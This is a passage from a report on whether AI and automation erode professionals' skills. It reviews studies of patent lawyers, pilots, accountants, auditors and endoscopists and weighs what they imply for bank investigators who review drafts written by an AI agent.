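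Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, named in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, also found a benefit. People who had worked from an AI-assisted synthesis of legal sources reasoned better in a later task without AI. The professors hadn't expected AI-assisted analysis to produce better results. In a reply on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), they concede that the artificial task may partly explain why the benefit lasted. They also advise lawyers to use AI only for narrow, well-defined parts of a project, whereas an agent that investigates a whole case does far more.

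The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from a call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. According to Yao, when the AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they ever had it, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions. But call centre workers usually find out within minutes whether a suggestion solved the customer's problem. Analysts who approve a closure don't get this prompt feedback, which Kahneman and Klein require.

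### The trial with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that most closely matches an analyst's work. Patent lawyers read an inventor's notes and write a document that has to survive hostile scrutiny years later. Beginners learn this under senior colleagues, and a draft can read well and still contain a serious mistake.

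Park's Korean-language summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), gives the fullest account of the design outside the paper. The researchers recruited 133 lawyers from 11 American firms and gave 90 of them, chosen at random, an AI writing tool called InFlow for three months. The other 43 worked without generative AI writing tools. InFlow could rewrite a selected passage, insert text at a chosen place, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies.

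The lawyers wrote part of a patent application for a fictional product after about ten days and did the same for another after about 90. Those with InFlow could use it both times. In another test at the end, all the lawyers had to correct a flawed AI-written patent draft without using AI and list its strengths and weaknesses. The draft's mistakes included "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used InFlow.

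| Test | AI allowed | Lawyers who finished (without InFlow / with InFlow) | Difference for the InFlow group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft, day 10 | InFlow group only | 35 / 70 | 0.34 standard deviations better |
| Writing a draft, day 90 | InFlow group only | 31 / 67 | 0.38 standard deviations better |
| Correcting a flawed draft, day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors 0.45 better; juniors no better on average |

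Lawyers wrote better drafts while they had the AI tool, and those with less than seven years' experience gained the most. When they later worked without it, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and Rodchenko, reports that the juniors' scores split, with more strong and more weak results. Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in Lichtenberg's (2026) *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*.

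After a bank installs an AI agent, its junior analysts' files could improve more than anyone else's, even if the juniors are no better at finding mistakes in a draft.

However, the result for juniors shows only that those who had the tool did about as well as those who didn't, not that the tool damaged anyone's skill. Both groups may have learned a lot in three months. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), called for the lawyers to critique drafts in both rounds, but Park describes them correcting one only at the end. Without an earlier score, nobody can tell how much any lawyer improved.

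Also, only 24 juniors corrected the flawed draft, 17 from the group with InFlow and seven from the group without it. By a rough calculation, the two groups' average scores would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The trial could easily have missed a gain or loss in the juniors' skill as large as the seniors' gain. A group of seven is also too small to show reliably that the tool made the juniors' scores more varied.

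About a third of the lawyers in each group didn't finish. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study, paid its direct costs and employs Autor's six co-authors, and that the firms draft patents for Google. Google had an interest in good results for its tool, which if anything makes the disappointing finding about juniors more believable.

According to Yao, Autor and colleagues suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, and that people may need a foundation of expertise before AI-assisted work can teach them much. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that would fit this. They followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often handed the task over, copied the result and checked it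 only superficially. If junior analysts treat drafts this way, they get less practice from each case than a senior would from the same draft.

The lawyers also did more of the work themselves than an analyst who approves drafts. They read the inventor's notes, decided what the document should claim and chose where InFlow should help. If juniors gained no measurable skill from a tool that left them in charge of the writing, junior analysts would probably not gain more from approving a finished case. But this inference rests on a very small group of juniors in patent law.

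### From three months to five years

Ninety days is about 5% of a five-year apprenticeship, and most of the other experiments lasted less than a day. These experiments can show that people fail to learn something from a particular piece of work, sometimes from the first session. The losses can last for weeks. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

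A bank would need to know whether such a gap grows to project it over five years. The gap could grow because an analyst who missed the basics learns less from every later case. It could also close once the analyst reaches level 2 and has to handle a case the agent can't finish. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that three months is too short to establish effects on a career.

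Yao has the longest record, covering 10,419 competitive programmers between 2018 and 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more practice problems at the first attempt. Among programmers who hadn't appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs improved their ratings slightly less, by roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who had, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Yao's explanation is that people who let AI do their practice tend not to qualify. The difference is small, but these programmers were practising by choice and could see from every contest how good they were, whereas junior analysts have a queue to clear and rarely find out whether they were right.

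The senior lawyers' results in the patent trial are poor evidence of how today's beginners will develop. These lawyers had at least seven years' experience, so they had learned to write patents before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their results suggest that someone with that grounding can learn more by working with an AI. An analyst who joined a bank in 2026 and has only approved drafts doesn't have that grounding. Drafting agents are also too new for anyone to have followed such an analyst from their first day to a senior post.

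## Estimating how practised skill fades: pilots and accountants

Senior investigators who learned the job before agents began drafting investigations have that grounding. It is unclear how long their skill will last, because agents now do much of the work that kept them in practice. Pilots and accountants have used automation for much longer, and researchers have observed some of them trying to work without it.

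### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about operators of automated industrial plants. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever remains, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.
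2. People lose skills they don't use. Their hands become clumsy, and they struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. After years of watching, an experienced operator may have turned into an inexperienced one.
3. Operators have to take over when something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than normal at a time when they have less.
4. Watching doesn't make up for the lost practice. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.
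5. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it manually. Later operators won't have that experience.

Managers often try to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log. Bainbridge pointed out that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An investigator's signature on an agent's draft may be equally weak evidence that the investigator thought about it.

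She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. But a bank will be tempted to cut training as its agent improves.

Her paper is mostly reasoning, with few measurements. She made an exception for operators who deal with alarms all day, because their normal work gives them plenty of practice. Senior bank investigators who handle several difficult cases a week might keep their skill in the same way, provided they still investigate those cases themselves.

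### What pilots lose

Pilots provide some of the best evidence on how practised skill fades, because autopilots do most of the flying on modern airliners and researchers can safely switch them off in a simulator.

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. The pilots had to approach a runway in cloud and a crosswind with one engine shut down, then abandon the landing and climb away. They had no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Ebbatson and three colleagues published the study in a journal in 2010.

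An examiner judged 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker than the rest. Total flying hours didn't predict how well a pilot did on any measure, but recent practice predicted some. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily, and this practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in steadiness. Ebbatson found links between recent practice and 12 of his 74 measurements, when chance alone would produce about four. These links may partly reflect that pilots who are good at flying by hand choose to do it more often.

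All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check. The check tests whether pilots meet a minimum standard, which even the weaker ones did, so the airline couldn't tell from a pass who was getting rusty.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected long-haul and short-haul airline pilots, both captains and first officers, fly an approach by hand in a simulator. The long-haul pilots, who normally made only two or three landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than the short-haul pilots, who made 16 or 17. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience did. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, also found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

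These three studies mostly tested control of the aircraft, which has little to do with investigating a bank customer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, also tested the pilots' thinking. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator at NASA and turned off different parts of the automation.

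The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet when the pilots flew that way towards the airport, they strayed from just one of 48 assigned courses. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot on, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the flight computer, they had to work out their position from radio beacons and paper charts, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Only one of the 16 made no errors. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum safe height for the approach.

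The pilots still knew how to operate the beacon equipment, but they had trouble when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read a height off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner, quoted in Inside Science, called keeping a mental picture of the flight up to date "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers then secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults.

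| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind the true height | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator pointing the wrong way | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't follow it up. Five never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 slowed until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

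### Why the split matters for investigators

Investigators work at a desk, so they have no equivalent of the pilots' hand skills, which lasted. Their job consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking the pilots did badly: keeping track of an unfolding situation, choosing what to check next and working out why two facts conflict. If the same pattern holds for investigators, which is an inference, they have more to lose from disuse than pilots do.

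The altimeter test is especially similar to reviewing a draft. A reviewer of the garden furniture importer's case might well notice that £310,000 is a lot for a small company. But noticing this doesn't help if the reviewer then accepts the two invoices without looking up the freight company. A bank that tests only whether its investigators can spot red flags would miss this weakness.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots made more navigation errors if their thoughts wandered from the flight more often, and this accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots. People who follow what the automation is doing may therefore keep more of their skill. But weaker pilots may also concentrate less, and the researchers weren't sure that people can be trained to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

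Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings during their airline's regular training did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. A bank could make the same mistake if its refresher training drills investigators on the same few typologies every year.

The study tested only 16 volunteers. It shows that their thinking skills were weak in 2014, but it had no earlier scores to show how far those skills had declined. An older experiment does show a decline. As Casner and colleagues recount, in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand control survived surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly.

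### Air France 447 and the rules on manual flying

In June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up, and it fell for more than three minutes.

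The crash looks more like never-skilling than deskilling on the account of the BEA, the French accident investigator, though it has become the standard example of what automation does to pilots. In its final report, published in 2012, the BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall, despite a warning that sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It criticised the cockpit displays and described how cooperation between the two pilots broke down. It also listed a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, and in handling unreliable airspeed readings there, among the contributing factors. It didn't find that the crew had once had these skills and lost them by relying on the autopilot.

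In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded to the wider concern about manual flying by advising airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Later that year it made a binding rule that gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in simulators for full stalls, unreliable airspeed readings, and hand-flown arrivals and departures. It repeated the advice on manual flying in 2017 and issued longer guidance in 2022.

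It is hard to tell whether any of this improved pilots' skill. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. No published study appears to have measured their skill before and after the changes.

The kind of practice matters too. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left the flight director on. The researchers thought this probably wasn't enough, because the pilot flies by hand but still follows the computer's guidance on where to go. Editing an agent's draft could have the same weakness.

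Flying also became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it. A skill can fade while the system improves, so evidence that pilots are rusty is not an argument for removing the autopilot. It does mean an airline can't assume its pilots will cope when the autopilot disconnects.

### The accounting firm that forgot how to do its job

Office work produces less data than a flight simulator, but one accounting firm's experience is closer to a bank's. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines a northern European company, which it calls AccComp, that had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books for other businesses.

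Part of the work was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over the years it is used, which is called depreciation. AccComp's country has different depreciation rules for tax and for accounting, so an accountant has to track the gap between the two from year to year. The written rules gave little practical guidance, and people learned the job mainly by doing it.

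In 2008 AccComp bought software that did nearly all of this automatically and well. The accountants soon stopped thinking about the calculations. One accountant with 15 years at the firm saw no danger in this because the software "worked". Another copied the software's suggested answers into replies to the tax office.

AccComp had three safeguards. The software could explain its calculations, its maker offered training, and the firm appointed one accountant to attend that training and pass the knowledge on. But the other accountants rarely opened the explanations, and one admitted to tuning out of the internal sessions because the software already covered the material. Managers encouraged staff to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and never tested what they knew. A bank could easily have an agent that explains its reasoning, regular training and a designated expert, and get as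 little from them.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no fixed-asset functions. They didn't realise how much their staff had come to depend on the old one. The designated expert was unhappy with the decision and left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation, because the old software had always recorded them and some accountants hadn't known anyone needed to. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors.

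Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened as a loop. The software made a hard task easy, so the accountants relied on it. Because it kept working, they became complacent and no longer followed its steps, kept up with the rules or checked its results. As their skill faded, the task would have become even harder to do by hand, which gave them more reason to rely on the software. A similar loop involved managers. The firm was performing well, so they saw no reason to enforce training, and the accountants' skill faded further.

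AccComp eventually recovered much of the skill it had lost. The accountants studied the tax rules, worked backwards from old files to see how the software had reached its figures, and solved example cases in workshops. Training became compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. This is encouraging for a bank, though AccComp still had a manager who understood the work, and it could get help from consultants who had never stopped doing it.

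"Forgot" describes some of the accountants better than others. The one with 15 years' experience had once known the work well, but two colleagues had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. All three looked equally competent for seven years.

The evidence comes from one firm and mostly from what people remembered. The researchers interviewed 13 of its staff, starting after the software had gone, and had no measurements of skill from before, during or after its use. AccComp's software was almost always right, so the lost skill did no visible harm until the firm took the software away. A bank's agent that sometimes recommends closing a reportable case can do harm while it is still in use. But reviewers who keep catching an agent's mistakes have more reason to stay alert than AccComp's accountants did.

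### Auditors and their decision aids

Large audit firms have long used software that guides auditors through checking a company's accounts. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which predicts that professionals will rely heavily on a decision aid when the task is complex, they know the aid well and it suits the way they think about the task. The theory also predicts that, over time, experienced people lose knowledge they no longer use (deskilling) and newcomers never acquire it (never-skilling).

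In *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) asked auditors at three international audit firms to list the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew, without their firm's software. Auditors whose usual software gave little help listed more relevant risks than those whose software gave a lot. Coming up with risks unprompted is close to an investigator's task of noticing what is missing from a file.

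The auditors averaged about six years' experience, according to *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018). The paper also describes a similar comparison by Stuart and Prawitt (2012) between two firms, one of which gave its auditors much less room for independent judgment. Auditors from both firms did equally well on simple tasks, but those from the stricter firm did significantly worse on complex ones. A bank that tested its investigators only on easy cases might therefore miss a loss of skill on complex ones.

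These comparisons can't show that the software caused the difference, because each firm chose its own software, and a firm that prefers strict procedures may also hire and train people differently. Dowling and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and its evidence as preliminary.

Arnold and colleagues provide stronger, randomised evidence on a related question, whether better software design can reduce the loss of skill. They had 67 novice accountants work through six realistic client cases over three days, each using one of four versions of a decision aid. Some versions arranged the information the way experts organise it in their minds, and some displayed explanations automatically instead of waiting for the user to ask. Both features helped the novices organise their own knowledge more like experts. AccComp's accountants might have learned more if the explanations had appeared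 automatically. But everyone in the experiment used some version of the aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether people learned as much from the best version as they would have without one.

Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, argue that advances in design have made some of these systems' weaknesses worse. Their paper is theoretical, though, and the audit software in the older studies mostly guided people through their work, while a drafting agent does far more of the work itself.

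### Whether investigators would lose skill the same way

Automation doesn't always weaken people's skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that meta-analyses covering well over 100 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a student using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. The paper hypothesises that generative AI might be different because it also composes the answer. An agent that drafts investigations is a fairly clear example of this.

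A pilot whose airspeed readings fail may have less than a minute to work out what is happening, while an investigator has days and can look up the rules or ask a colleague. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. A rusty senior investigator who has to build a case without a draft may therefore be slow but still get it right. The extra time helps less when the investigator already has a convincing draft.

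Senior investigators may also get more practice than pilots. A long-haul pilot lands two or three times a month, whereas a senior investigator may work on complex cases every day. If the agent drafts only routine alerts, the seniors could keep their skills as long as juniors keep sending them difficult cases. If it drafts the complex cases as well, the seniors will be in much the same position as AccComp's accountants. A bank therefore needs to know which of its senior investigators still build cases from the records, and how often.

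Nobody can yet say how fast an investigator's skill would fade. Pilots showed clear losses in thinking skills after four months without flying, and American rules set six months without practice as the limit for flying on instruments. Ebbatson found differences linked to practice in the previous month alone, though these were in handling the aircraft. The loss of skill at AccComp was discovered after seven years, but testing might have revealed it much earlier. A cautious manager would plan for some loss within months, especially of steps that investigators seldom use, and would expect a deeper understanding of how businesses and launderers work to last longer.

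Pilots must also prove their skill regularly in simulators that can reproduce rare emergencies. The British, American and European laws described earlier don't require anything similar of investigators. These checks don't guarantee skill, since Ebbatson's weaker pilots had just passed one, but without them an airline would know even less about how well its pilots can fly.

A bank should worry most that, unlike a pilot's or an accountant's, its failures may go undiscovered. When an aircraft is close to stalling, the control column shakes. AccComp was forced to retrain its staff because clients and the tax agency wrote within months to ask about wrong figures. If a bank wrongly closes the garden furniture importer's case, the owner has every reason to keep quiet, so the bank may never learn that its investigators need retraining.

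## Reading the evidence from medicine

Hospitals record how often their doctors find what they are looking for, so researchers can compare the same doctors' work before and after they start using AI. Most of this evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel. In a Polish study, experienced doctors who had started using AI found fewer growths without it than they had before. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

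### What the AI does in a colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel and inspects the lining on a screen while slowly drawing the camera out. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The doctor usually removes a polyp on the spot, and a laboratory examines the tissue. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality. The AI analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

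The AI seems to help, but how much is uncertain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials. Doctors in those trials found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. The gain can be much smaller in everyday work. In the 17,604 procedures in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, the rates were 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and doctors did not find more of the advanced ones, which are the most likely to become cancer. Zhou's own hospital stopped using its AI after a three-month trial showed no clear benefit.

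### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the system.

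Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every 100 of the later patients had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

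The patients seen before and after the AI arrived may have differed, because nobody could assign them at random to the two periods. The later group included more men (45.4% against 38.0%), who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the reason for the colonoscopy is unknown for more than a third of all patients. Zhou thinks some differences probably remained after the adjustment.

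Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This left the centres with free appointments, which they filled from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the AI on. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors rushed or tired. However, these figures exclude the screening colonoscopies done before the suspension, so the doctors may have been no busier overall. It is harder to rule out a change in the kind of patient they saw.

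On days with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was better than on AI-free days but no better than before they had the AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may not have got worse. Or the doctors may have become so much less watchful that the AI made up only half the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. If they are right, trials that compare AI-assisted doctors with unassisted ones may overstate the AI's benefit, because the unassisted doctors are already used to working with AI. A bank could make the same mistake by comparing its agent's work with that of investigators who have come to rely on the agent. To avoid this, the bank would need figures from before it introduced the agent.

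The fall also varied widely between doctors and centres. Detection rates dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the 19 doctors. For the 14 men, they dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has just had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of the software it uses.

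It isn't clear that the doctors missed anything dangerous. The average number of adenomas they found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before they started using AI and eight afterwards. With numbers this small, though, the study could easily have missed a real change.

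### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani questioned whether people with 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so nobody can check whether they hurried on AI-free days.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the AI. They cite a 2022 eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which found that people's eyes moved less when an AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box to appear may keep waiting when the AI is off. A bank would find a lapse like this easier to fix than a loss of knowledge, which takes retraining.

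van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer a more cheerful interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on getting the camera into blind spots. This is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

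Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori answered several such letters, saying they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to give definitive conclusions. Some press coverage made stronger claims. Scientific American wrote that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", although it also quoted Mori as saying that researchers still need to confirm the effect.

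### Studies in Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The study included 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched 2,356 colonoscopies done with the AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it.

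The researchers kept a running tally of each group's detections to see whether its performance was rising or falling. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced kept improving, even in the rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no clear change without the AI.

This is some evidence against deskilling, but doctors may well improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that never used the AI. A 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that some of the research team had developed the AI. It also says, wrongly, that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors. All 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced, so their results can't show what happens to beginners.

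Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial polyps. Okumura's group, in their *Reply to Henry and East*, say that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm, so a doctor would be unlikely to overlook one because the AI had drawn a box around something else. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for. That explanation seems more likely, although a similar distraction could affect an investigator whose draft lists a dozen minor red flags.

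Mori also worked on the Norwegian study, which is the best designed of the three for measuring lasting effects. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, planned in advance, in which 13 doctors at three clinics worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the trial, seven of them had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. They performed another 5,013 in the trial between November 2021 and June 2025. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

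| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After removing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Six experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After they lost it, their rate was still higher than at the start, but the three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did few colonoscopies in that phase, which pushed the group's figure up. Adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy almost eliminated the difference (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The AI made no clear difference to the six experienced doctors, either while they had it or afterwards. Three of them did better at the end than at the start and three did worse.

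Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither learned anything lasting from the AI nor lost any skill by using it. They suggest the Polish result differed because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely, so any harm might fade once people stop using the AI. But the Japanese doctors were also moving between rooms with and without AI, and they didn't get worse, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

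Another possibility is that Norway's experienced doctors ignored the AI and so never came to rely on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it.

The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm. If the Polish doctors were mostly missing tiny adenomas, a similar change in Norway would not have shown up. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the polyps the researchers counted, but a smaller fall is still possible.

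Together, these studies don't establish that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review based on searches up to August 2026, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or a weak design and needs testing. A bank can reasonably treat the result as a reason to measure its own investigators' skill, but it would be a mistake to quote the six-point fall as a forecast.

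### Doctors in training

To tell whether an AI causes never-skilling, researchers need to compare its users with similar beginners who trained without it. Few studies do this.

The seven less experienced Norwegians had no such comparison group. On average they did their last-phase colonoscopies about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and a beginner might be expected to improve in that time. Their lack of progress may not be due to the AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, so some of these doctors may already have reached their normal level. Three of the seven also did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, which is too few to judge them by.

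*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) did have a comparison group. The retrospective study covered 6,000 patients of six endoscopists, some of whom had first trained with AI and some without. When these doctors later worked independently, the AI-trained group's adenoma detection rate was 5.3 percentage points higher. That group also spent 0.8 minutes longer inspecting each bowel, so training with the AI may have taught them to look more patiently. This is the most encouraging result for the hope that beginners can learn from an AI. However, there were only six doctors, and they were not randomly assigned to their training, so the AI-trained group may simply have been more careful.

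The gap is bigger when trainees use the AI during the test itself. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of the 33 patients they examined with AI and 27.2% of the 81 they examined without it. These figures compare work done with and without the AI's help, so they are not evidence of learning.

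Levartovsky and Kopylov, two other doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's boxes instead of polyps. They want hospitals to follow young endoscopists for years and to hold regular sessions with the AI off. There is little evidence either way so far, because most of the studies tested doctors who could already do the job.

### Surgeons who lost their turn at the operating table

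The clearest account of beginners losing their chance to learn comes from robotic surgery and predates today's AI. Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology, published it in 2019 after observing surgery at five hospitals for two years and interviewing people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals.

In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant. A resident, a doctor training in the specialty, begins by holding tissue out of the way and gradually takes over more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon can control the instruments from a console without that help. Residents therefore spent much of their time watching and could no longer learn by gradually doing more.

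A minority of residents became competent anyway, through what Beane called "shadow learning", methods that their hospitals discouraged or didn't know about. These residents specialised in robotic surgery early, which left them with less general training. They practised on simulators and studied videos of operations when they were supposed to be learning from real patients. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required.

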